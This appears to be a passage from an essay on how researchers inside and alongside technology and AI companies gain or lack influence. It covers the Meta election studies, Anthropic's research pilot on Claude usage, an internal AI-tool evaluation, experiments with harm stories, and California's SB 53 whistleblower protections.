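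There is less evidence about academics on leave than about people in the other arrangements. A professor with a university job to go back to can resign over a bad decision more easily than someone who depends on the company for a salary. But if the leave is short, the professor may spend much of it learning whom to persuade. The economists Google and Anthropic hired in 2026 are the best-known examples, and it is too early to tell whether any of them will change a product.

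### The Meta election studies

In August 2020 Facebook (2020), which renamed itself Meta the next year, announced a partnership with 17 outside academics. They would study how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans' political attitudes during that year's election. Two professors who already chaired committees of Social Science One, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academics and chose the other 15. The company promised several safeguards:

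- The academics would take no pay from the company.
- Both sides would record their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so that readers could later see whether any results were missing.
- Facebook could review drafts and remove confidential or personal information, but could not reject a paper.
- An outside ethics board would approve the studies, and people would give explicit consent before researchers analyzed their individual data.
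- Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, would observe the project and report on it publicly.

Facebook expected the first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest. The first four of a planned 17 came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. By then Wagner had attended about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, and the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that he thought Meta had mostly kept its promises. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

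Wagner gave his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). The academics controlled the design of the studies and the wording of the papers, but only within limits that Meta set. They could ask some people to stop using Facebook and show others posts in chronological order. Some of the academics wanted to invent new features and test whether these reduced polarization, but Meta refused. The academics also never had the raw data on their own computers. Scholars who study social media companies often get such data by becoming temporary employees, but this group had ruled that out to stay financially independent of Meta.

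Outsiders also had trouble knowing what to ask for. One team asked for network data, showing who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible and that another team was using some. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. An employee who regularly talks with the people who run the database is much more likely to hear about such data in time to use it.

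Meta also influenced the order of the papers, which shows that a company can affect what the public hears first even under a contract that forbids a veto. Meta's researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. The academics agreed, and there was a good practical reason to do so, since experiments are quicker to analyze. This order produced headlines suggesting that Facebook had not ruined politics after all.

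The contract also could not control how Meta described the results. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that the company's platforms did not "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed they did. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

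The partnership had even less influence on Facebook itself. To prevent interference, the original rules barred the research team from sharing findings with anyone else at Meta until a few weeks before publication. This kept executives from burying unwelcome results but also delayed any response to them. Wagner thought the delay made major platform changes unlikely before the 2024 election. The team later relaxed the rule to let Meta's researchers share unpublished results inside the company once an academic had presented them at a conference.

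Meta paid for the studies, but refusing pay also meant that the academics used money from their own institutions for research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner pointed out that experts in many other countries couldn't afford to do this.

### Anthropic opens some of its data

Six years later, Anthropic tried a faster and narrower version. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with a lab at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Each group chose its own questions and received an analysis of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic began the partnerships in February and published early results in August.

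The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, confidential information, and accuracy. They also said the researchers could publish findings inconvenient for the company. Stanford's researchers found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude tasks with serious consequences, such as those that affected others or were hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

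The outside researchers saw no conversations. They wrote questions, a version of Claude answered them for each conversation, and a tool now called Anthropic Insights grouped the answers into categories. Anthropic's own researchers also use the tool without reading conversations, but they can rewrite a question many times over several weeks. The outside researchers had to practice on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations.

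A badly worded question could ruin a study of harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. If 2% of 250,000 conversations contained a real problem, such a question would produce 5,000 genuine answers and 245,000 trivial or imaginary ones. Someone who can't read the conversations would struggle to tell the two apart. Each study also used a new random sample, so nobody could follow the same users for months to see whether they grew lonelier.

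Here too, the researchers were only as independent as the company allowed. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and its Societal Impacts team had the final say on what data to share. It removed or edited categories covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study, and told the researchers why. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude. That may well have been right, but Oxford had no way to check. Unlike Meta, Anthropic did not have an outside observer follow the whole project, though it released the data the researchers had received, so others can reanalyze it.

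Anthropic doesn't mention any change to Claude that resulted from the three studies. The clearest effect came from a small audit of a narrow question that the company had already decided it wanted answered. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the data. They couldn't, but they did link one category to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to require many more users in each category before releasing it.

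### In-house evaluation without authority

An employee can follow up on her findings as Stanford's researchers can't, but she may still not learn what became of them. In *“The Wizard” of AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Business Anthropology*, Vogel (2026) gives a fuller account of her team's study of an unpopular AI coding tool. The chief technical officer had chosen the tool months earlier, and it had probably cost millions of dollars. The team had three weeks for the research, and leaders looked for flaws in the team's methods throughout while pressing for positive results.

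The team met the same pressure when it evaluated other AI tools. One took notes at meetings, but people had to correct its summaries, which used up the time it was supposed to save. The company introduced every tool the team studied, if it hadn't already. Vogel couldn't tell whether anyone acted on the team's recommendations or even passed them to more senior managers. She writes that her team protected the data but did "massage the language" of its reports.

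Vogel advises other anthropologists to offer solutions along with bad news, use neutral wording, and look for executives who value careful research. This is sensible for someone who wants to keep her job, but it can shift attention away from the main finding. The team recommended clearer communication, easier access to the coding tool and better training, none of which would help much with the experienced engineers' complaint that the tool wrote code like an intern's. Vogel doesn't name the company, and hers is the only account, but she has little reason to exaggerate how weak her position was.

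### What a role description can promise

Managers could settle some of these problems before anyone takes the job. Five terms are worth writing into a role description, though the evidence for them varies.

The first arrangement is a place in release decisions, which takes more than an invitation to the meeting. The role description should state when the researcher first sees a model, whether she can delay its release, and who can overrule her. The best evidence for this concerns timing. Fisher's visitors asked their questions early enough for scientists to act on them, while OpenAI's testers raised their doubts about GPT-4o late. Deng and colleagues also found that leading firms have set up steering committees and oversight boards for responsible AI, and that staff there report clearer mandates, though a clearer mandate doesn't necessarily change decisions.

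A second term would require the responsible manager to answer each objection in writing by accepting the recommendation, rejecting it with a reason, or saying what further evidence would settle the matter. Vogel would then have known what happened to her reports. The answers would also help the company check how often its researchers were right. No study seems to have tested such a rule in an AI company. Lawyers may dislike the rule because a written refusal is useful evidence in a lawsuit, but the record would also help a manager who had a good reason to refuse.

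The researcher also needs the right to escalate an unresolved objection to someone who doesn't manage the team she is criticizing. Some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also recommend a route outside the company when internal ones fail, but how to support people who use it remains an open question. The case for escalation is based mostly on the many interviews in which staff describe losing disputes to more powerful colleagues. These interviews show that staff want a higher authority to appeal to, but they don't show that the authority would agree with them.

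The evidence is better for putting engineers and social scientists on the same team. Suchman's research group at Xerox included programmers, so it could build a working system for Caltrans, and the mixed team in Pittsburgh redesigned its migraine program after the fieldwork. Deng and colleagues found that companies tend to assign engineers and data scientists to core model development first, which leaves few for fairness testing. A named engineer for two days a week is therefore much more useful than a promise to "work closely with engineering." A company can also change what it rewards. Some of the studies describe workplaces where documenting a model's evaluation well counts toward an employee's performance targets, so it no longer depends on goodwill.

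The last term sets the conditions for publication in advance. The Meta and Anthropic partnerships show that a large company can give up its veto and still protect confidential data. Such a company could give its own researchers a similar contract, with a short list of reasons for changing a paper and a deadline for the review. The contract should define "accuracy", because a reviewer can call almost any unwelcome conclusion inaccurate. Employees would still have less protection than the professors, since Meta couldn't dismiss Stroud or Tucker.

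None of the five terms would stop a company from abolishing the post. Deng and colleagues report that design, user research and policy roles in responsible AI are often fragile, so even a researcher who has negotiated an excellent job description may not keep the job for long.

### Stories for reluctant developers

Formal rights don't make developers interested. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, began by observing a technology organization where data scientists mostly ignored the detailed templates it had written for assessing the harms of its AI systems. One data scientist said she would use the templates only if she had to, and another team filled them in afterward to satisfy clients.

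The researchers then built a program that used a language model to invent alarming but plausible stories of harm from a developer's own project. In one story, an AI system schedules elevator repairs by how much each elevator is used. The accessibility elevator has only one regular passenger, a disabled employee, so the system keeps postponing its repairs until he is trapped inside for hours.

In an experiment, 29 practitioners each looked for possible harms in their own project twice, first without any stories and then with two. They were randomly assigned either vivid stories or blander ones of similar length.

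| | Blander stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average time with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Nahar and colleagues summarize this as ten times more time spent on the task, but people with vivid stories spent only twice as long in total as those with bland ones. They spent some of that time reading, since participants could ask for more stories, and one read five. The number of new categories is better evidence that they were thinking harder. One participant, who worked on code generation, had dismissed the subject and listed no harms at first. After reading the stories, they conceded that a model could become too attuned to English.

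It is much less clear whether anyone built a better product. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. All six respondents who had read vivid stories described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on data. But people who had changed nothing were probably less likely to reply.

An ethnographer meets real cases of this kind, so she doesn't need a language model to invent them. A true story about a user could get an engineer to read the rest of her report. But a story can hold attention whether the harm affects one user or a million, and engineers may fix the most memorable problem instead of the most common one. She should accompany the story with the best available estimate of how common the harm is.

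### What outside rules add

Wagner suggested that regulation should protect researchers inside social media companies so that they could share more data and speak more openly about how their employers work. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives similar protection to staff at AI companies, but mainly to those who work on catastrophic risks.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a responsible person in the company. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction,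 committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Most social research falls outside this definition. A finding that a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier does not qualify. Even evidence that it had contributed to 60 suicides in different places probably would not, because they would not be a single incident. A scientist has more protection if she discovers that her employer is breaking a law, since California already forbids companies to punish any employee for reporting that to a government agency. This could cover illegal discrimination or the unlawful collection of children's data, but not a harm that is legal. It also does not give her a right to publish.

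Large AI developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports about catastrophic risk or violations of SB 53. The person who made the report receives monthly updates. Officers and directors receive a quarterly summary unless the report implicates them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A good role description would include similar provisions for a written answer and the right to escalate. The law doesn't require companies to open the channel to reports about loneliness or job loss, but they could choose to do so.

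Outside advisers get less protection. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. People in the position of the clinicians who advised OpenAI on users in distress would probably not qualify, however much they learned about the danger. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, but the Institute for Law & AI puts the state's fine at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is very little for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

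The federal government has obtained voluntary promises from AI developers instead of passing a law. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by December 31, 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

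These published commitments do not mention social research. "Model safety" could include a chatbot's effects on its users, but *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of what the technical plans will cover. Each company hires its own auditor, so the company and the auditor will presumably decide together what the audit includes.

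Outside rules can strengthen a researcher's position when they cover her subject. Deng and colleagues found that staff often win support for responsible AI work by pointing to regulation. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys they reviewed that asked practitioners to rank concerns, and it is also the concern with the most established laws. The new rules may also strengthen the position of researchers who study weapons and cyberattacks, and companies could then move staff and money to that work from research on how chatbots affect their users.
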